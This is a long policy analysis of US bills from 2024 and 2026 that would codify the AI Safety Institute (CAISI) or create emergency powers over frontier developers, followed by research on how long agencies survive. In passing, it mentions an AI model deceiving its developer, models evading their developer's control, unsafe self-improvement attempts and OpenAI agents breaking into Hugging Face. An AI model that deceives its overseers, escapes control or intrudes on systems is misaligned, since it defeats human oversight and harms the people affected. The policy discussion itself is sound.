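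The bill authorized only $10 million, the amount Congress had already appropriated for the institute that year, and only for one year. The committee amended the bill before approving it, but the $10 million remained in December, when the Congressional Budget Office estimated the bill's cost in *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the House's AI task force, saw little point in a new law on these terms. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," he said, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. The article states that neither bill included dedicated funding, which is correct only if that means an appropriation, because H.R. 9497 did authorize money.

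### Other bills of 2024

At least two other bills would have set up a body with some responsibility for dangerous AI. According to BillTrack50's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act would have created a voluntary database of AI incidents and an AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA). The center would have studied the security of AI systems, including how attackers might tamper with them, so its work would have only partly overlapped with the catastrophic-risk functions.

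In December 2024 a group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Republican, and Jack Reed, a Democrat, introduced the other bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the two main bills, it focused on catastrophic risk and would have regulated companies. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee developers' safeguards against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber misuse. The senators introduced it days before the session ended, too late for it to pass, and Romney was about to retire.

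### The Senate committee and Cruz's objections

The Senate bill started late. The Commerce Committee planned to take it up in May 2024 but pulled it from the agenda, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). More delays followed. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that by 30 July Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, including one to replace the whole bill. On 31 July, just before the summer recess, the committee held its markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it.

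The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Cruz wanted the committee to do it first. His amendment to rescind the order lost 14 to 12, along party lines. Cantwell objected that the order was not "in any of the legislation before us today", according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). That wasn't quite true of the text the committee sent to the Senate, which cites the order in a clause on sharing government datasets, though not in the section on the institute.

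Cruz's argument about the origin of the institute's tasks was stronger. According to MeriTalk, he said the bill took Biden's directions to NIST and "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute". Both Biden's order and the bill covered red-teaming and the labelling of AI-made content, so a senator who wanted the order revoked could reasonably object to making part of it permanent.

He also attacked the reasons for having such an institute, in an opening statement printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He said that AI's existential dangers "are all theoretical", and that wealthy AI companies exaggerate them, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud rules that protect them from smaller competitors. He called this "regulatory capture" and warned that it would drive innovation to China. He wanted AI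 legislation to be "incremental and targeted", like his own bill against fake explicit images of real people, and accepted that Congress could already guard against some risks, including cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

The companies' behaviour gives some support to Cruz's argument that the bill would protect large companies from competition. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all endorsed the Senate bill in the week of the vote, according to Transformer. The bill's text supports the argument less well. Regulators protect large companies by imposing costs that small ones can't afford, and this institute had no power to impose requirements on anyone. Cruz could reply that voluntary standards often become requirements once courts or government buyers start to rely on them. His remark about theoretical dangers has held up less well than this argument, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in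 July 2026, though that was far from the kind of catastrophe he had in mind.

Cruz lost the argument about the order but changed the bill. Tsalidis and Klein list four amendments that the committee adopted:

- Cruz's fourth amendment required the president to forbid federal agencies from promoting certain ideas about AI, such as that it should be "designed in an equitable way".
- His fifth barred temporary fellows, consultants and contractors from inherently governmental work and required yearly audits of them. This matches his complaint about company employees in government.
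- Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, excluded China from the international alliances on AI standards that the bill would promote.
- Young added a foundation that could raise private donations to support NIST.

The approved text also has a new clause that bars organisations under the control of certain foreign governments from using the institute's resources.

Cruz's fourth amendment went further than NIST's removal of "AI fairness" from the consortium's agreement in March 2025. If the bill had passed in this form, the move away from fairness would have been written into law. A committee with a Democratic majority adopted the amendment and then passed the bill by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). Democrats may have accepted the amendment to get the institute, or expected to remove it later.

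Cruz was still not satisfied and said he would oppose the committee's AI bills on the floor unless their sponsors amended them first (FGS Global, *AI Policy Newsletter*, 2024). The threat was serious because the Senate passes most minor bills by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Sponsors can overcome a refusal with 60 votes, but the procedure takes days of floor time, which leaders seldom spend on a small agency.

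### The House committee and the bill's supporters

The House Science Committee, which had a Republican majority, approved H.R. 9497 on 11 September, two days after its introduction. Tech Policy Press's *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* records a voice vote there too. Cruz's party was divided, and the House bill addressed several of his complaints in advance. It didn't use Biden's name for the institute, would expire after six years, and ruled out regulation more thoroughly than the Senate bill.

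The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements of the bill from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere, Scale AI, a trade association, Carnegie Mellon University, and nonprofits including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding rules for advanced AI, also welcomed the Senate bill in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024).

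In October a group of companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote to Congress in support of the legislation. They argued that codifying the work "before the end of this year" would help the United States keep its influence over technical standards, according to NOTUS. Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee had made a similar case in *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, which presented its vote as a way to "maintain United States leadership in the global race" for AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who became a co-sponsor after the election, told NOTUS that agencies could share the experts at NIST instead of each trying to hire its own.

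Hardly any of these arguments were about weapons or loss of control. Supporters probably chose the ones most likely to win Republican votes, which was sensible. But if Congress had passed a bill so that the US would lead the world in standards, it would have had no strong reason to object when Lutnick gave CAISI the same goal.

### The defence bill and the end of the session

Observers did not expect the two bills to pass on their own. The law firm Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (August 2024) suggested that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, meant to attach AI provisions to legislation that Congress had to pass at the end of the year. Tony Samp, a lobbyist at DLA Piper, told Axios on the day of the Senate markup that November and December had "always been the window" for a compromise on AI (*Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills*, 2024).

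The obvious way to pass the legislation was to attach it to the NDAA, which had included the National AI Initiative Act four years earlier. Schumer and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had been negotiating an AI package for months. After Trump won the election in November, Obernolte still told NOTUS that he was "highly confident that at least part of it" would pass, whether in the NDAA or elsewhere. Lieu thought there was "a reasonable shot". Trump's promise to repeal the order behind the institute gave them a new reason to hurry.

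Negotiators published the final NDAA on 7 December without the institute. Axios reported that the deal between Johnson and Schumer "didn't materialize". The bill did include measures that had little to do with defence, such as up to $500 million for regional technology hubs. It also provided for an AI Security Center at the NSA, much as the Secure AI Act had proposed. The NSA had opened a center of that name in September 2023 on its own authority, so the bill codified one AI body that had begun without a statute but not the institute.

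The following week Schumer told the Senate that he and Johnson had agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans chose to walk away after the election. Axios also blamed a few Senate Republican holdouts, including Cruz, who saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. Cruz was about to become chairman of the Commerce Committee. Axios reported that at the July markup he had proposed replacing the Senate bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar, and that no other senator had supported him. By December he didn't need other senators' support, because he only had to keep the bill out of the package.

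Foster gave a more general explanation, telling NOTUS that Republicans "never ever want to sign on to anything that might spend money" or look like regulation. That doesn't fit the facts very well, since Republicans in both chambers had sponsored the bills and the same NDAA authorized more than $3 billion to remove Chinese equipment from American telecommunications networks.

Young was more conciliatory. He said he would reintroduce the bill in 2025 and was "happy to call it something else". He also said nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection to it". Cruz had offered several, about capture, speculative risk and the scope of government, but most targeted Biden's order and the safety movement in general, and few addressed particular clauses of the bill.

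The last chance to pass the bills was to attach them to a temporary spending bill to keep the government open over Christmas. Party leaders published a long one on 17 December, full of unrelated measures, and Trump and Elon Musk turned Republicans against it the next day. Congress passed a much shorter bill instead. Even Cruz's own measure against fake explicit images, which was in the long version, had to wait until 2025. On 18 December, Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the full Senate, more than four months after her committee had approved it, and the budget office sent Congress its estimate for H.R. 9497. Both steps were routine, and the bills expired about two weeks later.

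### What a bill would have needed

The Senate bill may well have had the votes to pass. Democrats and the independents who sat with them held 51 seats, and four Republicans (Young, Rounds, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker) were sponsors. That makes 55, five short of the 60 needed to overcome an objection. The committee held no recorded vote on S. 4178, but on the same day it approved the CREATE AI Act, a bill for a national AI research facility, by 19 votes to 7. If all 14 members on the Democratic side voted for that bill, so did five of the 12 Republicans who took part. The same proportion of the Senate's 49 Republicans would have been about 20 votes, far more than the sponsors needed. The comparison is crude, since the bills were different and some Republicans might have deferred to Cruz on the floor. Still, S. 4178 seems to have failed more for lack of time and unanimous consent than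 for lack of support.

A vote in May might have helped, but not by itself. The committee would have had two more months before the recess, and members could have started to reconcile the Senate text with a House bill before the election. But Cruz could still have forced Schumer to spend several days of floor time on the bill. Schumer had judges and spending bills to pass, and adding the bill to the NDAA would have taken no extra floor time.

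The election mattered more. If Kamala Harris had won, Biden's order would have stayed in force, and Republicans who liked the institute but disliked the order would have gained little by waiting. Instead, their party was about to control the White House and both chambers, so they could write their own version in 2025. That prospect also made the bill's supporters want to pass it before Trump took office. A commitment from Trump's team to keep the institute under another name could have changed this. There is no public sign that anyone obtained one, though the administration Kratsios speaks for now wants to codify CAISI.

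The bill most likely to pass was therefore one close to the House text, included in the NDAA. The House bill's sponsors, who included the chairman of the House committee, had already given up the word "safety", any new money and any path to regulation. Young had offered to rename the body and edit the bill. The success of the NSA's center suggests that negotiators would accept an AI office from Biden's term if its purpose was security. A successful version might also have listed cyber-attacks, the one catastrophic risk that Cruz came close to accepting in his statement.

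Tsalidis and Klein thought the Senate bill "marginally better" overall, mainly because its provisions were more detailed, and urged Congress to merge the strongest parts of both bills. The important addition would have been the testbed programme, the only section that mentions biological and chemical weapons. It may not have been hard to add, since the Commerce Committee had approved a separate testbed bill, the TEST AI Act, in a block of uncontroversial measures. If negotiators had put testbeds into the NDAA with a renamed center, a duty to prioritise chemical, biological and nuclear risks might have become law without a fight over safety. But NIST and the Energy Department would have shared responsibility for it, with no dedicated funding.

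## What the American bills of 2026 would write into law

If Congress had passed a law in 2024, the institute would have gained a statute while it still had its founding mission. By the time Congress returned to the subject in 2026, the Commerce Department had rewritten that mission, and a new law could make the rewritten version harder to undo. A president can now restore a dropped task by having the commerce secretary issue a new list of tasks. If Congress fixed that list in law, the president might have to wait for Congress to change it.

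Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced their Future of AI Innovation Act, the first bill of 2026, on 26 February. According to Young's office in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), the new version reflects the priorities of Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute.

Three House texts followed. Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) succeeds his 2024 bill and keeps that bill's title, "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", for its main section. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also released a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which came out of the same framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of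 Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

### The four texts

The table compares four U.S. bills from 2026: the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, and the House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (the 16 June version, before the committee vote), *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (a draft) and *FRONTIER Act*.

| Subject | Future of AI Innovation Act | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
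|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation, in NIST | Center for AI Security and Innovation, in NIST | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, anywhere in the Commerce Department | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Mandatory duties | 17 functions, mostly writing guidance and best practices | Evaluate American and adversaries' models; support standards; report to Congress | 27 duties, including those of a licensing authority | Write rules for developers' safety plans; license private auditors |
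| Catastrophic risk | Examine safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse; weapons tests in separate testbeds | Set up a process for voluntary tests of cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risk | Examine safeguards; oversee audits that also cover loss of control | The whole subject of the bill, including loss of control |
| Funding | None authorized | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees | None authorized; limited fees |
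| Sunset clause | None for the centre; seven years for the testbeds | Five years | Three years for the centre | None |
| Power to compel developers | None | None | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits; fines of up to $1 million a day | The same kinds of duty, plus emergency orders; fines of up to $10 million a day for breaking an order |

The first two bills would write into law a voluntary office much like the present one. The draft would write the office into law and also give it authority over companies. The FRONTIER Act would create authority over companies but leave the institute out.

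### How much of the changed mission the bills would keep

Howard Lutnick's task list of June 2025 added some tasks and dropped others, and the institute's web page still carried it almost unchanged in November 2026. This table compares those changes with the three texts that would establish a centre.

| Change of June 2025 | Future of AI Innovation Act | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
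| Added assessments of rival countries' models | Absent | Included as a duty | Included as a duty |
| Told staff to focus on "demonstrable" risks | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Looked for covert malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems | Absent | Widened to flaws in any AI system | Kept |
| Dropped civil society as a partner | Reversed, through a consortium | Kept | Kept |
| Dropped the labelling of AI-made content | Reversed | Kept | Reversed |
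| Dropped allied institutes as partners | Reversed | Partly reversed: the director "may" work with them | Reversed |

The Senate bill takes much less from the rebranding than its sponsors claimed. It adopts the new name but keeps the mission statement from the text that the Commerce Committee approved in 2024. None of the centre's 17 functions concerns foreign models. NIST would have 180 days to set up a consortium that includes civil society, and would also have to coordinate with institutes abroad and develop tools for labelling AI-made content. One clause on government datasets cites Biden's Executive Order 14110, more than a year after Trump revoked it. The sponsors may have talked up the rebranding to win over the administration. They dropped one concession from 2024, the section on Ted Cruz's amendment against promoting "equitable" AI, but kept the yearly audits of temporary fellows.

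Ten of the functions are new since 2024, and many have little to do with danger, such as curating a list of occupations for AI training and examining how the government can use AI against fraud. The one new function on weapons is to examine "safeguards and best practices" against the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The centre could do that by reviewing what companies already publish, without testing a model. As in 2024, the bill puts weapons tests in the testbed programme that NIST would run with the Energy Department.

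H.R. 9363 is much closer to the institute's web page. Both provide for voluntary testing agreements, assessments of American and adversaries' models, and consultation with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. Passing the bill would therefore make Lutnick's interest in foreign competition a legal duty. But the bill is wider than the page in several ways that matter for catastrophic risk:

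- It leaves out the word "demonstrable", adds radiological and nuclear threats, and provides for classified tests as well as unclassified ones.
- It requires the director to assess "any potential security vulnerability, flaw, or malign foreign activity" that results from AI systems, whoever made them. An American model that deceived its own developer would probably count.
- It requires an annual report on capabilities that AI systems might plausibly gain in the coming years, with a focus on those most important for national security.

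A director could study loss of control under either of the last two duties, but could also leave it out, because the bill never mentions it.

The duties on weapons also give the director a lot of discretion. The director must "establish a process" for voluntary tests of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but would meet that requirement even if no developer used the process. The director must also "conduct evaluations" of the most capable models, but the bill doesn't say what to test them for. The director also defines the "covered frontier systems" to which these duties apply.

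Two clauses deal with the institute's troubles of 2026. The director "may" publish evaluations, so the White House could lawfully repeat its order to stop publishing them. But the president's office would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. White House officials could still ignore the centre's advice.

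The draft Great American AI Act combines most of the Senate bill's functions, some word for word, with tasks from the institute's page and a new system for overseeing companies. It would bring back labelling and the work with allies, but keep the narrower search for hidden dangers, since the duty on vulnerabilities covers only systems that foreign competitors develop.

The wording of these bills would only partly lock in the changed mission. H.R. 9363 would let the director take "any other action" needed to measure AI risks, and a later president could use that clause to widen the work without going back to Congress. The budget is a more serious obstacle to widening it. Tasks the law requires, including the comparison with foreign rivals, have first claim on money and staff, so a director who wanted to test for loss of control would have to do so with whatever was left.

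The bills also differ in how long they would last. H.R. 9363 would expire after five years, so a poor list of duties would not bind anyone for long. The Senate's centre would have no end date. The draft's sunset clause would end only the section that founds the centre. If Congress did not renew that section, developers might still owe incident reports to a director whose office no longer existed.

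### The gap between $20 million and $100 million

H.R. 9363 would authorize $120 million over six years, and the draft would authorize $300 million over three. The institute currently gets $10 million a year. If Congress passed H.R. 9363 this December, the centre would close in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal 2032, so the bill's last year of funding would be mostly useless.

Both figures come from Obernolte. When the House Science Committee considered H.R. 9363 in June, he called its $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the figure in his own draft. He argued that the centre would have too many responsibilities for $20 million, according to Roll Call, but withdrew the amendment. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed, and that members would have a better idea when the bill was ready for the floor. Zoe Lofgren,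 the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported him, FedScoop reported.

The obstacle seems to have been the House rule, reported by Transformer, that limits what new bills may authorize. Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the Science Committee, did not mention a rule in the remarks Roll Call quotes, but they are consistent with one. He told members he supported a higher figure but wanted to authorize the centre "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", and he promised to work with the sponsors on the number. An amendment that most of the committee might have liked could therefore have kept the bill from reaching a vote of the full House.

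Obernolte gave up less than it appears, because appropriators could go on providing $10 million a year under either ceiling. A higher ceiling would mainly help the centre's supporters, who could cite it when asking for more money.

The draft's fees, which H.R. 9363 lacks, could matter more. The centre could charge large developers and licensed auditors for the cost of its work and spend the money "without further appropriation". With its own income, it could keep operating through a year in which Congress or the White House wanted to cut off its funding. But the draft provides only that the director "may" charge fees, so a director who opposed the work could decline to collect them.

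Obernolte also withdrew an amendment on staff. The bill lets the commerce secretary hire technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president, but caps the number at 15. Read literally, the cap covers everyone appointed under that part of the bill, including ordinary employees. PRIA's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a bill tracker's summary, applies it only to technical experts, which is surely what the sponsors intended. The draft has no cap.

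### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Codifying the institute would put into law what a commerce secretary can already do with developers' consent. But a secretary cannot create a power to stop a company from training or releasing a model simply by announcing it. That power does not exist because no statute grants it.

The FRONTIER Act would apply that power to catastrophic risk, which it defines in more detail than any bill that would found a centre. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways: by giving assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, where that assistance isn't publicly available; by carrying out a cyber-attack or a serious crime without meaningful human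 oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The third would put loss of control into federal law by name.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of company. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses, to check continuously whether its precautions are adequate.

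An emergency order could begin with one of these organisations. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The procedure would then run as follows:

1. The secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
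2. The order can stop training, release or the company's own internal use of the model, in whole or in part. It also covers modified versions and, unless it says otherwise, later models trained largely on the first one's outputs.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide it and must show adequate evidence.
4. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. To go on, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and is renewable only on fresh findings.
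5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. No court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds, so the government could halt a company's main product for six weeks without a judge's approval. That is a serious objection to the design, though the short deadlines and the secretary's burden of proof partly address it.

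The act would also limit the government. Any official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. Commerce made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026. If the act had been in force and imminent catastrophic risk had been the reason, Commerce would have had to put its grounds in writing and give the company a hearing. It could perhaps have avoided these requirements by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

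The power would still depend on who held office. The secretary "may" issue an order but is never required to. The under secretary for AI security advises, but the secretary can act without the under secretary's agreement or refuse to act despite it. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for one, and the section does not specify who would carry out the assessment.

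*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the new office would be weak. The bill creates it in a single line of the definitions. The under secretary would have 180 days to write several sets of regulations, but the bill authorizes no money and gives no special hiring power. Unlike other under secretaries of commerce, this one would not need the Senate's approval. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold above which the law covers a model but could not lower it, even if smaller models became dangerous.

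The post also criticises the sponsors for starting afresh when the June draft had given most of this work to the institute. The post says the institute is unlikely to function well soon, because its director, Chris Fall, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had both just left, but doubts that a new office would do better. Christiano's departure weakens the case that the institute's work on loss of control has continued.

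The FRONTIER Act would therefore write catastrophic risk into law but do nothing to support the government's own testing for it. It could also conflict with H.R. 9363, which Obernolte sponsored too. Like the 2024 House bill, H.R. 9363 would bar the use of information a developer shares with the centre to regulate that developer. The developer could therefore argue that the secretary had no right to base an emergency order on the centre's tests. Congress could resolve this by adding one sentence, which neither bill currently includes.

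### What the different sides want

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said the administration wants a codified institute that concentrates on standards, which is the narrowest version. In 2024, large AI companies supported both bills to codify the institute. H.R. 9363 would suit them because it would keep what they share confidential, require the director to consult developers before publishing any standard, and give the centre no power over them.

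The Democrats who sponsored the 2024 bills have since moved towards compulsory rules. Cantwell's new bill is entirely voluntary, but she has also written a framework that would require developers to report incidents promptly, including loss of control over AI agents and unsafe attempts by AI systems to improve themselves. Ted Lieu, who introduced the House bill with Obernolte in 2024, plans to push an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes both proposals in its survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

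Other proposals in the survey differ on which body should do the work. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models, which could build on the institute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent AI safety agency. If Congress created either new agency, a statute for the institute might matter little, because the catastrophic-risk work could move there.

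The most divisive part of the FRONTIER Act is its pre-emption of state law. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it has in mind. States could still protect children, enforce general consumer and criminal law, and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general who opted in would also receive reports and could sue for penalties.

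Sponsors argue that a developer should face one set of rules on a subject covered by federal law. The case against this is stronger than usual because the bill gives the federal office so little. States would lose their own laws in exchange for an under secretary with no authorized budget, whom the commerce secretary can choose without a vote. If the secretary had no interest in the subject, the states could not regulate it themselves. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 as a state legislator, will join the House in January, so the clause will have at least one well-informed critic there.

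Trahan has begun to change the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

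### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of the four is law, and there is no report of a floor vote on any of them.

- The Future of AI Innovation Act has gone no further than its introduction in February, as far as the public record shows.
- H.R. 9363 has made the most progress. The Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, but PRIA lists no roll-call votes on it, and its most recent co-sponsor joined on 14 July. It has seven co-sponsors, five of them Republicans.
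- The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft. Its sponsors have moved its main parts into separate bills.
- The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day of its introduction, 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records nothing after that. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November.

All of these bills will lapse unless enacted before the current Congress ends in early January. As in 2024, the NDAA is the quickest remaining route, and H.R. 9363 would be the easiest of the four to attach because it costs little and nobody on the committee voted against it. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators were still trying to merge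 the two when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

There is no public sign that the talks include a clause on the institute. The AI measure with momentum is a limit on chip sales to China, which the leaders of both parties in the House support after a scandal involving the head of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) also calls the defence bill's future uncertain, because the parties disagree about total military spending and renewed military action against Iran.

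Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the November elections and will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the next Congress. Hakeem Jeffries is set to become speaker of the House, and Schumer will lead the Senate majority again. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write AI bills.

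The new majorities make the timing less worrying. A bill that passed this December would probably resemble H.R. 9363 and require the comparison with foreign rivals. One written in 2027 would come from a Congress whose leading Democrats want to require reports on loss of control. The drawback of waiting is that the commerce secretary can go on changing the institute at will, but H.R. 9363 as written would restrain the secretary only loosely. The better argument for passing it now is that it has support from both parties and the White House, which a more ambitious bill may lack.

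Democrats can pass bills in the House on their own, but they will need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and Trump can veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House.

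## How bodies that do have statutes have fared

Supporters of the American bills assume that a founding statute makes a body last. Political scientists can test this because Congress founded some agencies by law, while presidents and cabinet secretaries founded others by executive action. The research supports the assumption fairly well, but there is much less evidence on whether a statute also protects the work an agency does, which is what matters for the catastrophic-risk functions.

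### How long American agencies last

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tracked 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had ended by the close of that period. That is 59 percent, though Lewis reports 62. He used a Cox model, which estimates how different factors raise or lower an agency's risk of ending in a given year, if it has lasted that long.

Agencies founded by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The risk of ending was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The risk also roughly doubled when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress.

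Both political conditions turned against the US AISI in January 2025. By Lewis's estimates, those two changes alone would multiply an agency's yearly risk by about 3.3. A founding statute would cut that multiple to about 1.6, which is still higher than the risk for an agency without a statute in Biden's last two years. The calculation is rough because the estimates are averages over very different agencies, but it suggests that a statute would have offset only part of the election's effect.

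Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, reanalysed nearly the same data to estimate lifespans. A founding statute raised an agency's chance of lasting 15 years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and its chance of lasting 50 years by 20 to 30 points. Some other ways of insulating an agency from the president had larger effects. His estimates imply that a statute lengthens an agency's typical life by about 60 percent, while freedom from the normal White House budget review roughly quadruples it. Only 39 agencies had that freedom, and many had several protections at once, so the second estimate is much less certain. It is still a reason to take the fees in the draft Great American AI Act seriously, because a centre with its own income would depend less on the president's budget.

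Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, compared simple averages for 425 agencies that began between 1946 and 1995:

| How the agency began | Number of agencies | Average years it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | 180 | 17.6 |
| Order of a cabinet secretary or agency head | 172 | 12.1 |
| President's executive order | 43 | 8.8 |
| President's reorganization plan, which Congress could block | 30 | 18.6 |

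These averages are too low, because many of the agencies were still running when the data ended, but they are useful for comparison. The US AISI belongs with the second group, because Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced it. Agencies that began with a reorganization plan lasted as long as the ones Congress founded, although Congress had only declined to object to the plans. This may mean that support in Congress matters as much as a statute. These few agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, may also have lasted simply because they were important.

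An agency that begins by executive action can also get a statute later, as the sponsors want for the American institute. The Peace Corps, which still exists, began this way. Howell and Lewis describe how President Kennedy founded it by executive order in 1961, after Republicans had rejected the idea. By the time Congress considered a statute, the Corps had 362 staff in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, so members would have found it hard to refuse one.

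An agency's age may also affect whether it survives. According to Carpenter and Lewis's *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), the risk of termination peaks about five years after an agency begins. The American institute turned three in November 2026, so if it follows this pattern, its risk will peak around 2028.

### What survival leaves out

Congress is more likely to legislate for a body that many members value, and those members would probably protect it even without a statute. Lewis controlled for an agency's size and function and for whether government was divided when the agency began, but he had no direct measure of how strong its supporters were. The true effect of a statute could therefore be smaller than he estimated.

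He also left out advisory commissions, research institutions and offices too small to be listed in the government's official manual. A small research office inside NIST would probably not have been in his data.

The biggest limitation of the claim that statutes protect agencies is that Lewis measured, as he notes in a footnote, "the durability of organizational structure not function". He did not count an agency as ended if officials had only renamed it or moved it whole to another department. By that standard, the American institute has survived both of its name changes, and the British one its new name and its move to the Cabinet Office. Lutnick's rewriting of the American institute's tasks would not appear in the data either.

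Counting agency closures can also overstate how much work ends. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis notes that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once Congress has legislated for it. No law requires the institute to perform its catastrophic-risk functions, so they lack this advantage.

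### British agencies after a change of government

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 ended in that time. Using a Cox model, they found that a body's risk of ending depended very little on how far the government stood politically from the one that had founded it. One might have expected bodies to be abolished whenever the other party took power, because a British government with a majority can repeal a statute far more easily than an American president can.

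Executive bodies, which have their own functions and usually their own staff and budgets, had about half the yearly risk of advisory committees. Regulators had about half the risk of bodies that represent consumers or other groups. The executive group included some bodies that ministers had set up without a statute, so these figures don't directly test the effect of having one.

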